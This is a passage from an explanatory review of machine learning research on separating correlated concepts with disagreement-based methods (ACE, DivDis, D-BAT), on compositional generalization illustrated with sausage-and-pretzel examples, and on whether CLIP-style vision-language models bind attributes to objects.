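- birds on land or water
- faces in which all the labelled women are blond and all the labelled men are dark-haired

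Of the other two datasets, one contains points on a plane and the other contains pairs of sentences. The team varied the mix rate of the unlabelled data from 0.1 to 1.0 and ran each configuration three times. They tested ACE with lower bounds of 0.1 (ACE 0.1) and 0.5 (ACE 0.5).

They measured how well the two heads together captured both concepts, compared with ordinary training. On average across the six collections, ACE 0.1 did best at a mix rate of 0.1, and ACE 0.5 did best at mix rates of 0.5 and above. DivDis had its best results at 0.5 and D-BAT at 1.0, as Benoit, Jiang and colleagues had found.

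ACE also had trouble unless its lower bound was below the true rate and fairly close to it. ACE 0.5 did badly at low mix rates, as expected, because it had to find disagreements that didn't exist. ACE 0.1 did worse as the mix rate rose, even though 0.1 is a correct lower bound for all those rates. At higher rates it trains on only a small part of the available disagreement, which apparently isn't always enough to separate the concepts.

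D-BAT's median accuracy was low at every mix rate. Daniels and colleagues think this is because its initial network has to learn one concept on its own for the next network to disagree with. If neither concept is easier to learn, the initial network may learn a blend of the two, and training the next network to disagree with a blend doesn't isolate either concept.

These scores are for the best matching of heads to concepts, which the team chose using the test labels. This is a fair way to test whether the network has learned both concepts, but a user would still need some labels to tell the heads apart. The team mostly chose the training settings without labels from the new data, which makes the test more realistic than in earlier work.

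Aligned AI partly funded the research, two of the authors worked there, and a patent on ACE was pending, according to the paper. The people who made the comparison therefore had an interest in its result, though they also reported conditions in which ACE performs poorly.

### Waterbirds with some exceptions in the labelled pictures

Complete correlations are rare in ordinary photo collections, so Daniels and colleagues also used the standard version of Waterbirds. According to Pagliardini and colleagues, 95% of the birds in its training pictures are on the matching background, compared with 50% in its test pictures. A classifier that relies on the background therefore misclassifies one in 20 training pictures and half of the test pictures.

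The table gives percentages, and the ± figures are presumably standard deviations over repeated runs. For the last column, the team gave one head the bird labels and the other the true background labels. Both heads had only the bird labels in the other columns.

| Method | Bird accuracy | Background accuracy | Worst-group bird accuracy | Worst-group bird accuracy with background labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
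| Ordinary training | 84.7 ± 2.9 | 63.1 ± 2.9 | 51.1 ± 10.2 | not reported |
| D-BAT | 60.2 ± 19.4 | 68.7 ± 1.5 | 33.1 ± 23.4 | 50.3 ± 5.4 |
| DivDis | 91.0 ± 3.2 | 72.9 ± 1.3 | 67.7 ± 8.1 | 66.9 ± 3.2 |
| ACE 0.1 | 88.9 ± 1.3 | 74.0 ± 3.6 | 53.9 ± 12.8 | 54.3 ± 8.8 |
| ACE 0.5 | 92.8 ± 0.4 | 90.7 ± 1.1 | 70.9 ± 2.3 | 75.6 ± 7.0 |

ACE 0.5 clearly beats ordinary training on the worst group, at 70.9% against 51.1%. Its lead over DivDis is only 3.2 points, well within DivDis's range of 8.1. The paper's main text calls this lead substantial, but the evidence better supports the table's caption, which calls the two results comparable.

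The difference is much larger in the background column, where ACE 0.5 got 90.7% right and DivDis got 72.9%, even though the bird labels contradict the background in 5% of the training pictures. Both of ACE's heads use the same representation, so it must record the bird and the background in a form that a weighted sum can largely separate. An ordinary classifier's representation may not do the same, because ACE trains the shared layers along with the heads, and the penalty for agreement can change what those layers record.

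The lower bound matters a lot here too. ACE 0.1 reached only 53.9% on the worst group, about the same as ordinary training. The new pictures had a mix rate of about 0.5, which matches the bound that did well.

The table may also make the older methods look worse than they are. Lee and colleagues reported worst-group accuracies for DivDis of 85.6% and 81.0% on standard Waterbirds, depending on how they tuned its settings, compared with 67.7% in the table. Both ways of tuning had the advantage of using labels from the new distribution, but the 70.9% for ACE 0.5 is still well below what DivDis, its main competitor, achieved with that help. DivDis did poorly on standard celebrity portraits, where it reached 55.0% even with the most informative tuning, compared with 81.1% for a method that gives extra weight to pictures an earlier classifier got wrong.

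The gap for D-BAT is even larger. Pagliardini and colleagues reported an average accuracy of 88.7% on Waterbirds, against 60.2 ± 19.4% in the comparison with ACE. They tried several weights for the disagreement penalty and chose 0.0001. Daniels and colleagues tuned without labels from the new pictures and used 0.15, which is 1,500 times as large. They note that D-BAT usually works best with a very small weight and that they had no principled way to set it. A large weight could easily force the second network to contradict correct answers, so the 33.1% is weak evidence about how D-BAT performs when it is tuned well.

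The caption of the Waterbirds table also mentions test labels, but the sentence is unfinished. The experiment probably used the labels to match heads to concepts, as the other experiments did.

### Estimating the mix rate

A user with unlabelled pictures doesn't usually know the mix rate, since calculating it requires both concepts' answers. Daniels and colleagues propose running ACE with several lower bounds and measuring its penalty on held-out pictures. The penalty should stay about the same until the bound exceeds the true mix rate, and then rise.

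In the ten-picture example, suppose each head has become a sausage or bun detector that gives its answer a probability of 0.99. At a bound of 0.2, ACE selects the two carrots, and the average penalty is about 0.02. At a bound of 0.3, it has to select a third picture, which can only be an ordinary hot dog or a bowl of soup. One head gives the "wrong" answer about that picture a probability of 0.99, which raises the average penalty to about 1.55. The user would therefore choose 0.2.

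The rise in the penalty was easy to see in the collections made by joining pictures, but less clear for birds and faces. Real concepts don't separate as neatly as sausages and carrots in the example, so the penalty presumably rises more gradually. Someone also has to choose a cut-off for how large a rise is too large. Daniels and colleagues chose theirs by looking at the true mix rates and the test results, and they say it still needs to be checked on other collections. The procedure also requires many training runs.

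### The network and the new pictures have to suit each other

Benoit and colleagues independently tested DivDis and D-BAT, but not ACE. They assumed that somebody could always pick the better head, so their results show the most these methods could achieve in those settings. The choice of network still made a large difference. The best network was 10 to 20 points more accurate than the next best on both Waterbirds with a complete correlation and a collection of 65 kinds of household and office objects. No network was best on both collections. A good ImageNet score did not reliably predict good performance, since the network with the third-best score failed completely with DivDis on both.

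Changing only the unlabelled pictures can also change which network performs best. Benoit and colleagues divided ten kinds of small photograph into two groups of five and used D-BAT to train networks to tell the groups apart. They compared ResNet18, a network designed for pictures, with a simpler network called a multilayer perceptron, using the same labelled pictures throughout. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

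| Unlabelled pictures | Multilayer perceptron | ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|
| Set that suits the perceptron | 89.2% | 56.7% |
| Set that suits ResNet18 | 55.4% | 77.0% |

The two networks naturally learn different wrong rules from the labelled pictures, and D-BAT can correct a wrong rule only if the unlabelled pictures mostly contradict it. With hot dogs, one network might tend to learn buns and the other the reddish colour of frankfurters. Carrots in buns would help to correct the bun rule but could reinforce the colour rule. Benoit and colleagues built their picture sets to produce this reversal and tested it only with D-BAT, so their results are better evidence that it can happen than of how often it does.

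Adding more heads didn't help. With the second-best network on Waterbirds, the best D-BAT model had a worst-group accuracy of 57.1% whether there were two models or five. DivDis stayed between about 48% and 52%, and its performance dropped with a very large number of heads.

There is a mathematical reason to expect this. Eight new pictures allow 256 different sets of yes-or-no answers. One can choose 15 of these sets so that any two disagree about at least four pictures, but none gets more than four right. Fifteen heads giving these answers would be diverse, but none would do better than guessing. Benoit and colleagues prove a general version and conclude that the network must already favour rules like the intended one. Filan's blockchain example raised much the same difficulty.

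ACE trains the heads to give confident answers about the selected pictures, so it tends to place the boundary between "yes" and "no" where there are few pictures. Daniels and colleagues assume that human concepts also have boundaries in such places, and they cite the hypothesis that networks converge on shared concepts. This assumption is plausible for digits and perhaps for birds, but it is less convincing for breads and sausages, because sausage rolls, corn dogs and pretzel dogs could fill much of the gap between a hot dog and other baked goods.

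### Disagreement about the wrong features

Two heads can also disagree because of a feature unrelated to either concept. Suppose all the labelled pictures come from a canteen with white lighting and all the new ones from a restaurant with yellow lighting. A head could use the sausage rule under white light and reverse it under yellow light. It would fit every label and disagree with an ordinary sausage head about every new picture, but its rule would not involve buns.

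According to Pagliardini and colleagues, D-BAT's main limitation is that the new, unlabelled pictures introduce a shortcut when telling them apart from the labelled ones is easier than learning a different feature. They found that large networks take this shortcut more readily and need a smaller weight on disagreement. ACE avoids the extreme case in which the heads differ on every new picture, but Daniels and colleagues acknowledge that its heads can still disagree over unrelated features while fitting all the labels. They suggest adding a penalty for representing labelled and new pictures differently.

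D-BAT works better when the unlabelled pictures show the categories in question, but it can help even when they don't. In one of Pagliardini and colleagues' tests, each labelled picture paired a digit with a car or a truck, and ordinary training reached only 50.0% accuracy because the network relied on the digit. D-BAT reached 73.3% when the unlabelled pictures showed the same digits and vehicles in new combinations, but only 58.0% when they paired the digits with other things, such as frogs and cats. In the test with coats and dresses, accuracy fell much less, from 94.8% to 89.0%.

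More recent work has extended and criticised the use of disagreement but has not settled how well ACE works. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) describes a method that needs no separate collection of new pictures. The method blurs each training picture with a probability of 0.3 and trains the heads to label clear pictures correctly but disagree on blurred ones. This is convenient for training a system to flag unfamiliar pictures, but blurring a hot dog blurs both the sausage and the bun, so it does little to make the heads learn them separately.

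A count of disagreements changes in jumps, which makes it unsuitable for gradual adjustments of the weights, so training uses a smooth penalty instead. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) examines a related method that uses disagreement to detect harmful changes in a model's input. It finds that the smooth penalty for at least this method is inconsistent, meaning that minimizing the penalty need not maximize the number of disagreements, even with unlimited data.

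## Unseen combinations of familiar parts

ACE and the other disagreement methods need new pictures to separate a sausage rule from a bun rule. A classifier might not need those pictures if it has already learned from other foods what sausages and pretzel dough look like. Compositional generalization means correctly handling a new combination of parts or properties that the network has seen only in other combinations. A person who knows hot dogs and pretzels can pick out both parts of a sausage baked in pretzel dough the first time they see one. Whether a network can do the same depends largely on how its representation combines the parts.

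### The pretzel dough calculation

Suppose a classifier labels an image "hot dog" if its score is above 1.5, and a sausage and a split bun each add 1 to the score. The amount that pretzel dough adds depends on how the network represents it. Suppose the network describes bread with two numbers, a split bun is (1, 0), and the classifier gives the two numbers weights of 1 and 0. In one network, pretzel dough is (0, 1), which is unrelated to a bun, so it adds 0 and a sausage in pretzel dough scores 1, too low for the label. In another network, pretzel dough is (0.8, 0.6), which is mostly bun-like, so it adds 0.8 and the same food scores 1.8, enough to be labeled "hot dog".

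| Food | Score if the dough is unrelated to a bun | Score if the dough is mostly bun-like |
|---|---|---|
| hot dog | 2 | 2 |
| plain sausage | 1 | 1 |
| empty bun | 1 | 1 |
| plain pretzel | 0 | 0.8 |
| sausage in pretzel dough | 1 | 1.8 |

If the training pictures show the first four foods, both classifiers get all of them right, but only the second classifier accepts the sausage in pretzel dough. They have the same training labels and weights, so the different answers come entirely from the representation. Any dough that adds more than 0.5 puts the sausage over the threshold.

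Both networks may have recognised the sausage and the dough. Recognising the parts in a new combination is a different problem from deciding how far pretzel dough counts as a bun, and the experiments below mostly test recognition.

### Grids of shapes and colours

In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) trained networks to recognise two properties of each picture, such as a digit and its colour. If each property has $n$ values, there are $n^2$ combinations. The team trained on $k$ combinations for each value, or $nk$ in total, and withheld the other $n(n-k)$ for testing. With four shapes, four colours and $k = 2$, a network trains on eight combinations and is tested on the other eight. Other properties, such as position and rotation, vary without labels. If each shape can appear in 8 positions and 12 rotations, the eight training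 combinations give 768 different pictures.

| Image set | What the pictures show | Labelled properties | Values of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored-MNIST | handwritten digits in colour | digit, colour | 10 |
| dSprites | flat hearts | size, orientation | 6 |
| Shapes3D | computer-generated solid shapes | size, colour | 8 |
| FunnySprites | irregular outlines | shape, colour | 14 |
| PUG | realistic computer-generated animals | animal, background | 60 |
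| MPI3D | photographs of simple objects | shape, colour | varies |

The main network was a ResNet-50, a common design for image classifiers, with a separate head for each property. Uselis and colleagues deliberately made conditions favourable, for example by using the labelled test pictures to choose which version of the network to keep from training. A user without those labels should expect somewhat worse results.

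The networks still did badly when there was little variety. With three values per property and $k = 2$, they trained on six combinations and were nearly perfect on new pictures of those six. On the three withheld combinations, accuracy at recognising digits fell by about 78%. In every image set, though, accuracy on at least one property fell much less, by between 3% and 17%.

A likely reason is that the network used colour, the easier property, as a clue to the digit. In training, each digit appears in only two of the three colours, so each colour rules out one digit. In the withheld pictures, that digit is always the correct one. With ten digits and $k = 8$, each colour rules out only two digits, so it is a much weaker clue.

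### More pictures or more combinations

Uselis and colleagues then tested whether more pictures of the same combinations would help. With three values per property and $k = 1$, they increased the training set from 7,500 pictures to 30,000 for two of the image sets, and to as many as 120,000 for two others. Accuracy on unseen combinations stayed 60% to 80% below accuracy on familiar ones.

This test was extreme because when $k = 1$, every digit has its own colour, so no number of pictures could separate digit from colour, as in Armstrong's double MNIST. The team's test on the MPI3D photographs is more informative because it used $k = 2$, and more pictures of the same combinations didn't help there either.

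More varied combinations did help, even when the total number of pictures stayed the same. This table gives accuracy on the withheld combinations for ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, a newer design that divides a picture into patches.

| Image set | Combinations in training | Combinations withheld | Training pictures | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored-MNIST | 40 | 60 | 60,000 | 66.0% | 71.0% |
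| Colored-MNIST | 80 | 20 | 60,000 | 95.1% | 94.5% |
| FunnySprites | 182 | 14 | 60,000 | 80.1% | 66.0% |
| FunnySprites | 182 | 14 | 120,000 | not reported | 57.3% |

ResNet-50's accuracy rises by 29 points when the number of digit-colour combinations goes from 40 to 80, even though the number of pictures per combination falls from 1,500 to 750. In the last two rows, the vision transformer does worse with twice as many pictures, although this is a single comparison without a margin of error.

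These results suggest that a hot dog classifier would benefit more from photographs of sausages in bagels and flatbreads than from the same number of extra photographs of frankfurters in buns. Collecting more pictures from the web may not supply that variety. Uselis and colleagues looked at which adjectives and nouns occur together in LAION-400M, a web collection of about 400 million captioned pictures, and found that most pairs never do. Even plausible pairs such as "melted apple" are rare or missing.

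### What an additive representation makes possible

The team also studied how the representations changed as training became more varied. A representation is additive if each value has its own vector (a list of numbers) and a picture's representation is the sum of the vectors for its values. A red heart would then be represented by the "red" vector plus the "heart" vector. The team measured how close the actual representations were to additive using $R^2$, the share of the variation between pictures' representations that such sums reproduce.

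Networks trained on fewer than about 10% of the combinations learned poor features. Even a new last step, trained on every combination, recognised the properties less than 80% of the time. For networks in the middle range, up to about 75% of the combinations, a new last step trained the same way recognised both properties almost perfectly, but the network's own last step classified only about 60% to 80% of unseen combinations correctly. The representation contained the information, but the network's last step had learned to use it only for familiar combinations. When networks were trained on more than about 75% of the combinations, their representations became strongly additive, with $R^2$ above 0.8, and accuracy on unseen combinations passed 90% on most image sets. These boundaries are rough, and the paper gives the start of the middle range as 10% in one place and 25% in another.

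Uselis and colleagues prove that an additive representation makes very little variety sufficient. Two combinations per value are enough to build a last step that gets every unseen combination right. Here is a food version with three fillings and three breads:

| | Split bun | Bagel | Pretzel dough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurter | seen | seen | withheld |
| Carrot | withheld | seen | seen |
| Cheese | seen | withheld | seen |

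If $z$ is the representation, additivity means that

$$z(\text{frankfurter, pretzel}) = z(\text{frankfurter, bagel}) + z(\text{carrot, pretzel}) - z(\text{carrot, bagel})$$

Suppose two of the numbers in the representation are (3, 1) for the frankfurter in a bagel, (1, 4) for the carrot in pretzel dough and (1, 1) for the carrot in a bagel. The frankfurter in pretzel dough must then be (3, 4). Its first number matches the other frankfurter's and its second matches the other pretzel dough's, so a last step that identifies the filling from the first number and the bread from the second will get both right.

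In the proof, the $2n$ training combinations give $2n$ equations for the $2n$ unknown vectors. Contrary to the proof, these equations alone don't have a unique solution, because adding any vector to all the filling vectors and subtracting it from all the bread vectors leaves the sums unchanged. The result still holds because the vectors for each property are also defined to sum to zero, which rules out such shifts.

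The theorem needs strong assumptions. The representation has to be exactly additive, and the training set has to contain the same number of pictures of each combination, with the other properties varying evenly. The vectors also have to be nearly as independent as possible, spanning $2n - 1$ dimensions. For the 60 animals and 60 backgrounds in PUG, the representation would need at least 119 numbers. Uselis and colleagues expect this last assumption to fail as the number of values grows, though they think it can probably be relaxed. The theorem also shows only that one can compute the right last step, not that ordinary training will find it.

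### Networks trained on large collections

Large pretrained networks were trained on far more variety than the small grids contain, so their representations might already be additive. Uselis and colleagues tested four of these networks. One was trained on ImageNet's labels. Two were versions of DINO, which learns from pictures without labels, and the fourth was CLIP, which learns to match pictures with captions.

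First, the researchers computed the vectors from two combinations per value, as in the theorem, and used them to classify the unseen combinations. All four networks got more than 90% of the backgrounds in PUG right. CLIP did best on colours, and the newer DINO did best on properties such as shape and orientation. None was perfect on everything, so their representations are only partly additive.

They also trained small classifiers, called probes, on the pretrained representations. Some probes were linear, computing a weighted sum, and others were small neural networks. The table gives the probes' accuracy on FunnySprites when training covered 25% or 93% of the combinations.

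| Pretrained network | Linear probe, 25% | Small network, 25% | Linear probe, 93% | Small network, 93% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 59% | 55% | 79% | 82% |
| ResNet-50, DINO | 60% | 67% | 80% | 92% |
| Vision transformer, DINO | 68% | 70% | 86% | 95% |
| Vision transformer, CLIP | 61% | 64% | 76% | 84% |

Every probe improved with more combinations. The small network usually did better than the linear probe, which suggests that a weighted sum can't extract all the information about shape and colour in the representations.

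The pretrained networks did better overall than a ResNet-50 trained from scratch. But a combination that was new to the probe may not have been new to the pretrained network. CLIP's captioned training images could well have included something similar, so these results probably overstate how well it handles combinations absent from its training data.

### Models that can only add

If a representation is additive, a suitable last step can recognise the parts, but the model may still extend a rule about those parts incorrectly. *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?* (Lippl and Stachenfeld, 2024) shows which rules one class of models can extend.

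These are kernel models, which keep the representation fixed and train only the last step. They are a good approximation to some neural networks, especially very wide ones. The score of a new picture $x$ is a weighted sum of its similarities, $K$, to the training pictures $x_i$:

$$f(x) = \sum_i a_i K(x, x_i)$$

Lippl and Stachenfeld assume that the similarity between two pictures depends only on how many components they share. A sausage in pretzel dough is then as similar to a sausage in a bun as it is to a carrot in pretzel dough, because it shares one component with each.

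They prove that such a model can only add up values for the components and combinations of components it has seen in training. For a filling and a bread, the score of a training picture is

$$f = f_1(\text{filling}) + f_2(\text{bread}) + f_{12}(\text{filling, bread})$$

The last term lets the model learn any labels for the training pictures, because each pair can have its own value. But the weights start at zero, and a pair's weight changes only if that pair occurs in training. A sausage in pretzel dough does not occur in training, so its last term is zero and its score is $f_1 + f_2$.

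A new combination of three components may include pairs that occurred in training. If the sausage in pretzel dough comes with mustard, for example, the model can also use any values it learned for "sausage with mustard" or "pretzel dough with mustard".

The theory treats any two different breads as equally unlike each other, so it covers the pretzel calculation when the dough is unrelated to a bun but not when it is 0.8 bun-like. Lippl and Stachenfeld regard their neatly separated components as the best case and expect messier representations to have similar limits. They offer some preliminary evidence, including a proof that the same limit holds on average for random representations.

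### Memorization leak

Even when adding up the parts is the right rule, the model may rely too much on the specific pairs it saw in training. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this a memorization leak. It occurs because training favours small weights, which tends to spread the score over every feature that helps predict the labels, including the pair itself.

Suppose the pretzel classifier learned to give an ordinary hot dog its score of 2 by adding 0.8 for the sausage, 0.8 for the bun and 0.4 for the pair "sausage in a split bun". It still classifies the training pictures correctly. But pretzel dough that is 80% bun-like now adds only 0.64, and if the pair's 0.4 doesn't apply to the new bread, the sausage in pretzel dough scores 1.44. That is below the threshold of 1.5, so the classifier rejects a food it would have accepted without the leak.

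Lippl and Stachenfeld calculated the size of the effect for a simple addition task. Two symbols stand for numbers from −4 to 4, and the model has to give their sum. In training, at least one symbol in each pair comes from a small set of $p$ numbers that average zero. For new pairs, the model gives the true sum multiplied by

$$m = \frac{pS}{1 + (p-2)S}$$

Here $S$ measures how strongly the representation records each single symbol. If the representation doesn't record pairs at all, $S$ is 0.5 and $m$ is 1. If $S$ is 0.4 and every training pair contains a 0, then $p$ is 1 and $m$ is about 0.67, so the model's answer for 3 + 4 is about 4.7. If the training pairs can contain −1, 0 or 1, then $p$ is 3 and the answer rises to 6. More varied combinations reduce the leak, which fits what Uselis and colleagues found.

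Deep networks showed the same pattern when Lippl and Stachenfeld trained them on joined pictures of digits or everyday objects. The networks' answers for new pairs were too close to zero but roughly proportional to the right ones. In a convolutional network, which processes small neighbouring areas together, the effect was stronger when the two digits were closer. A sausage baked inside dough touches it on all sides, so the effect might be stronger there than for a sausage lying next to a pretzel, but this is a guess from experiments on digits.

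### Shortcut bias

The other failure occurs when a single component predicts most of the training labels. Lippl and Stachenfeld studied a task in which context determines which of two features matters. In a food version, a hot dog stand names foods by filling and a bakery names them by bread. The entries show whether each shop calls the food a hot dog.

| Food | At the stand | At the bakery |
|---|---|---|
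| sausage in a bun | yes | yes |
| carrot in a bun | no | yes |
| carrot in pretzel dough | no | no |
| sausage in pretzel dough (withheld) | yes | no |

A model could learn the real rule, because the training foods include each filling and each bread in both places. But answering "no" at the stand and "yes" at the bakery is right for four of the six training cases, and the model can memorize the other two. This shortcut gives the wrong answer for the sausage in pretzel dough in both places.

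In Lippl and Stachenfeld's version, each kernel model got either all or none of the new cases right. When they withheld every combination of the critical kind, as in the table, the shortcut was right for two thirds of the training cases, and only models that represented pairs strongly enough relative to single components learned the real rule. When they withheld fewer combinations, the shortcut was less accurate and many more models succeeded. Deep networks did better than chance on the easier versions and worse than chance on the hardest one, as expected if they had learned the shortcut.

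Recording pairs strongly therefore helps with this task, although it causes the memorization leak in the addition task. No single setting is best for both, and the theory can't predict which representation is better unless the rule is known in advance.

### A rule that no sum can express

If a classifier adds 1 for a sausage and 1 for a bun, a threshold of 1.5 requires both parts and a threshold of 0.5 requires at least one. A weighted sum with a single threshold can't express "exactly one of the two parts", which a canteen might use to find incomplete hot dogs.

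Let the sausage add $s$, the bun add $b$, and everything else add $c$, with a threshold of $t$. The rule needs

$$c \le t, \quad c + s > t, \quad c + b > t, \quad c + s + b \le t$$

Adding the two middle conditions gives $2c + s + b > 2t$, but adding the first and last gives $2c + s + b \le 2t$. These contradict each other, so no choice of weights can satisfy all four conditions.

A separate value for the pair solves this. If sausage and bun add 1 each and having both subtracts 2, the scores are 0 for neither, 1 for either one alone and 0 for both, so a threshold of 0.5 works. But a kernel model can learn the −2 only from pictures that contain both parts, so it may have a pair value for a sausage and a bun but none for a sausage in pretzel dough.

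Lippl and Stachenfeld tested a larger task of this kind, in which a model classifies whether two items belong to the same group. If A belongs with B and B with C, the model should also group A with C. Kernel models can't do this. In the first version of the paper, they also trained networks that could change their representations, and these succeeded. The networks came to treat members of the same group alike, so what they learned about A and B also applied to A and C. A convolutional network began to do this with pictures of digits, but only when the digits were some distance apart.

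The limit therefore applies to models with fixed representations, and a network that learns new features can sometimes get past it. Lippl and Stachenfeld describe their theory's match with deep networks as qualitative, and they didn't test very large models.

### Whether additive structure is necessary

Uselis and colleagues' 2025 theorem shows that additive structure is enough to handle new combinations. In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026), the same team argues that it is also necessary. They assume that each concept has two values, such as "sausage" and "no sausage", and that the classifier's last step is a weighted sum trained with the usual penalty. They also require the classifier to recognise every combination correctly after training on any permitted selection of combinations, and to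 give exactly the same probabilities whichever selection it trained on, a condition they call stability.

Under these conditions, the representation must be additive, and changes in different concepts must be at right angles to each other, which keeps the concepts from interfering. If adding a bun also moved the representation a little in the "sausage" direction, every bun would change the sausage score.

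The argument depends heavily on stability, which is a demanding condition. Two training runs could label every combination correctly but give the same picture probabilities of 0.90 and 0.92, and the theorem wouldn't apply to them. Uselis and colleagues call stability an idealisation and note that a representation can allow every combination to be classified correctly without being additive. The word "requires" in the title is therefore true only of a strict kind of compositional generalization.

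They also measured existing networks, including versions of CLIP and DINO. Additive sums accounted for about 40% to 60% of the relevant variation in the representations, compared with 12% to 42% in a random baseline. Networks with more additive representations were generally better at unseen combinations. The networks also differ in many other ways, so this correlation doesn't show that additivity caused the better results.

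The theorem does not settle the pretzel question, because it requires right angles only between different concepts, such as filling and bread, not between two values of the same concept, such as split bun and pretzel dough. The representation can be perfectly additive whether pretzel dough is unrelated to a bun or 80% bun-like.

Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, come closest to disputing the need for special structure. They found that ordinary networks learn to handle new combinations as the data and the network grow, without a design that keeps the parts separate. Their result and the seemingly opposite one from Uselis and colleagues (2025) both favour variety in the data. Redhardt and colleagues added more distinct tasks, each combining several modules from a shared set, whereas Uselis and colleagues added pictures of the same combinations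 as before.

The number of tasks the networks needed for training grew more slowly than the number of possible tasks. Larger networks also did better when there was enough data, even though they had more capacity to memorize. But the training tasks had to include every module, and they couldn't split the modules into groups that never appeared together. In the food grid, showing frankfurters only in buns and carrots only in pretzel dough would create such a split. Even with a perfectly additive representation, those pictures wouldn't determine the vector for a frankfurter in pretzel dough.

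Redhardt and colleagues also found that a weighted sum of the successful networks' internal activations could recover the modules. In one condition, the networks had to infer the task from examples. A weighted sum of those examples identified the modules less accurately than always guessing the average, but a weighted sum of the activations had an $R^2$ of 0.90. The networks had apparently separated the parts on their own. This doesn't show that their representations are additive, since a weighted sum can sometimes recover each part from a representation that isn't a sum of parts. The main tests used artificial tasks instead of pictures, so the results challenge the claim that engineers must build in the structure more than they challenge the claim that good image representations have it.

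### What shapes and colours leave out

In most of the laboratory sets, attributes such as shape and colour can be combined without changing each other. A heart has the same outline in red as in blue. Food is different, because dough hides most of the sausage inside it and changes shape in the oven. The network may have to recognise the sausage from one exposed end, which is harder than recognising a familiar shape in a new colour.

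The sets also have clearly separate values. A digit is a 3 or a 4, but many breads, such as soft pretzel buns and brioche rolls, fall between a split bun and a pretzel. Someone has to decide how many kinds of bread there are before drawing a grid.

Uselis and colleagues mostly used pictures of a single object, labelled with two of its properties. They expect more properties to make the task harder. A photograph of a lunch tray may contain several foods, sauces and hands, and you can know which parts are present without knowing how they are arranged. The combinations missing from food photographs also follow no regular pattern. Some are missing because few people would want to eat them, and others because they were invented only recently.

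The correct answer is also much clearer in the laboratory, where a network only has to label a red heart "red" and "heart". Labelling a food "sausage" and "pretzel dough" doesn't settle whether it is a hot dog, and none of these image sets includes a judgement of that kind. Researchers could test this by withholding particular combinations of filling and bread from training, checking whether the network recognises both parts in the new foods, and then comparing its hot dog scores with the share of people who use the name. If the network fails to recognise the parts, it needs more varied training pictures. If it recognises them but gives a different answer from most people, it probably rates the dough as more or less bun-like than they do.

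## Whether vision-language models see how parts are arranged

A sausage and bread make a hot dog only when the sausage is in the bread, so recognising the two parts isn't enough to recognise a hot dog. Binding means recording which property or role belongs to which object in an image, such as which object is brown or which is inside the other. Researchers have often tested binding in vision-language models, which process both pictures and text, because a sentence can state how the parts are arranged.

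### How CLIP scores any description

CLIP consists of two neural networks. One turns a picture into a list of numbers, and the other turns a piece of text into a list of the same length. Training uses batches of pictures with their captions, and adjusts both networks so that each picture's numbers become more like those of its own caption and less like those of the other captions. According to *Does CLIP Bind Concepts?* (Lewis, Nayak and colleagues, 2022), OpenAI trained the original version on 400 million picture-text pairs.

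To compare a picture $v$ with a description $t$, CLIP multiplies the two lists number by number, adds up the products, and divides by the size of each list (the square root of the sum of its squares):

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{v \cdot t}{\lVert v \rVert \, \lVert t \rVert}$$

Suppose the image of the sausage in pretzel dough has the representation (0.6, 0.8), the text "a hot dog" has (1, 0) and "a pretzel" has (0, 1). The image's similarities to the two texts are 0.6 and 0.8, so CLIP returns "a pretzel". If the user adds "a sausage baked in pretzel dough" and its representation is (0.7, 0.7), the similarity is 0.99, and CLIP returns the new description instead. The text representations play the same role as the weights in the last step of an ordinary classifier, so typing a new description creates a new set of weights without further training.

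CLIP therefore doesn't need a fixed list of labels, but someone still has to decide what "hot dog" covers. The long description scores highest in the example because it fits the food better, but a food that fits it could still be a hot dog. For a user who wants to know whether the food counts as a hot dog, the relevant number is 0.6. That number depends on which pictures people on the web captioned with those words, and those people weren't trying to define the category. Like the toy classifier, CLIP has to choose one of the options it is given, even when none of them fits.

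### Red cubes and yellow spheres

A comparison of this kind can miss the arrangement completely. Suppose both networks just add up one list of numbers for each thing they recognise. "Brown sausage, white bun" and "white sausage, brown bun" contain the same four words, so they have the same sum, and every picture is equally similar to both. An additive representation helps with new combinations when a picture shows one object, but with two objects it doesn't record which colour belongs to which. Researchers say such a model treats a caption as a bag of words.

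Lewis and colleagues tested whether CLIP pairs colours with the right shapes, using computer-generated cubes, spheres and cylinders in eight colours. CLIP had to choose the right label from five, so random guessing would score 20%. In pictures of a single object, it scored 92.39% on the main test set. With two objects, such as a red cube and a yellow sphere, the wrong labels included "red sphere" and "yellow cube", and the score fell to 31.40%. A model that recognised every colour and shape but couldn't pair them would have to guess among "red cube", "red sphere" and "yellow cube", and would score about 33%.

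The team also tested spatial relations, with labels such as "cylinder in front of cube". CLIP scored 0.00% on pictures of that arrangement. It always recognised the two shapes but chose a label that reversed their positions. Guessing wouldn't produce a zero, so CLIP was probably biased towards certain labels whatever the picture showed. However, the test set contained only this arrangement, and CLIP scored 26.80% on a larger set with the other arrangements.

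Further training on some of the colour-shape pairs made CLIP worse at recognising new ones. In pictures with two objects, it then scored 86.91% on those pairs but only 0.25% on new ones, apparently because it had learned to predict the training pairs. Lewis and colleagues concluded that CLIP represents a picture as a "bag of concepts", but acknowledged that more realistic pictures might give different results.

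### Horses that eat grass

*When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) used photographs instead of computer-generated shapes. In one test, the model had to choose between captions like "the crouched cat and the open door" and "the open cat and the crouched door". Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Across 28,748 such cases, CLIP scored 62% and BLIP, another vision-language model, scored 88%.

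Relations between objects were harder. The models had to choose between captions like "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse". CLIP scored 56% on spatial relations and 61% on verbs, while BLIP scored 66% and 56%. In a third test, the models had to pick the correct caption from a set that also included four scrambled versions of it, and some did little better than the 20% expected from guessing.

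Yuksekgonul and colleagues think the training task is responsible. When they shuffled the words of every caption in two standard collections, most models still matched captions to pictures almost as well as before. In a batch of varied web pictures, a photograph of a hot dog may be the only one whose caption mentions a sausage or a bun, and those words identify it in any order. A model can therefore do well in training without recording how the parts are arranged. The team added similar pictures and scrambled captions to the training batches, which clearly improved the scores.

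### Tests that a model can pass without the picture

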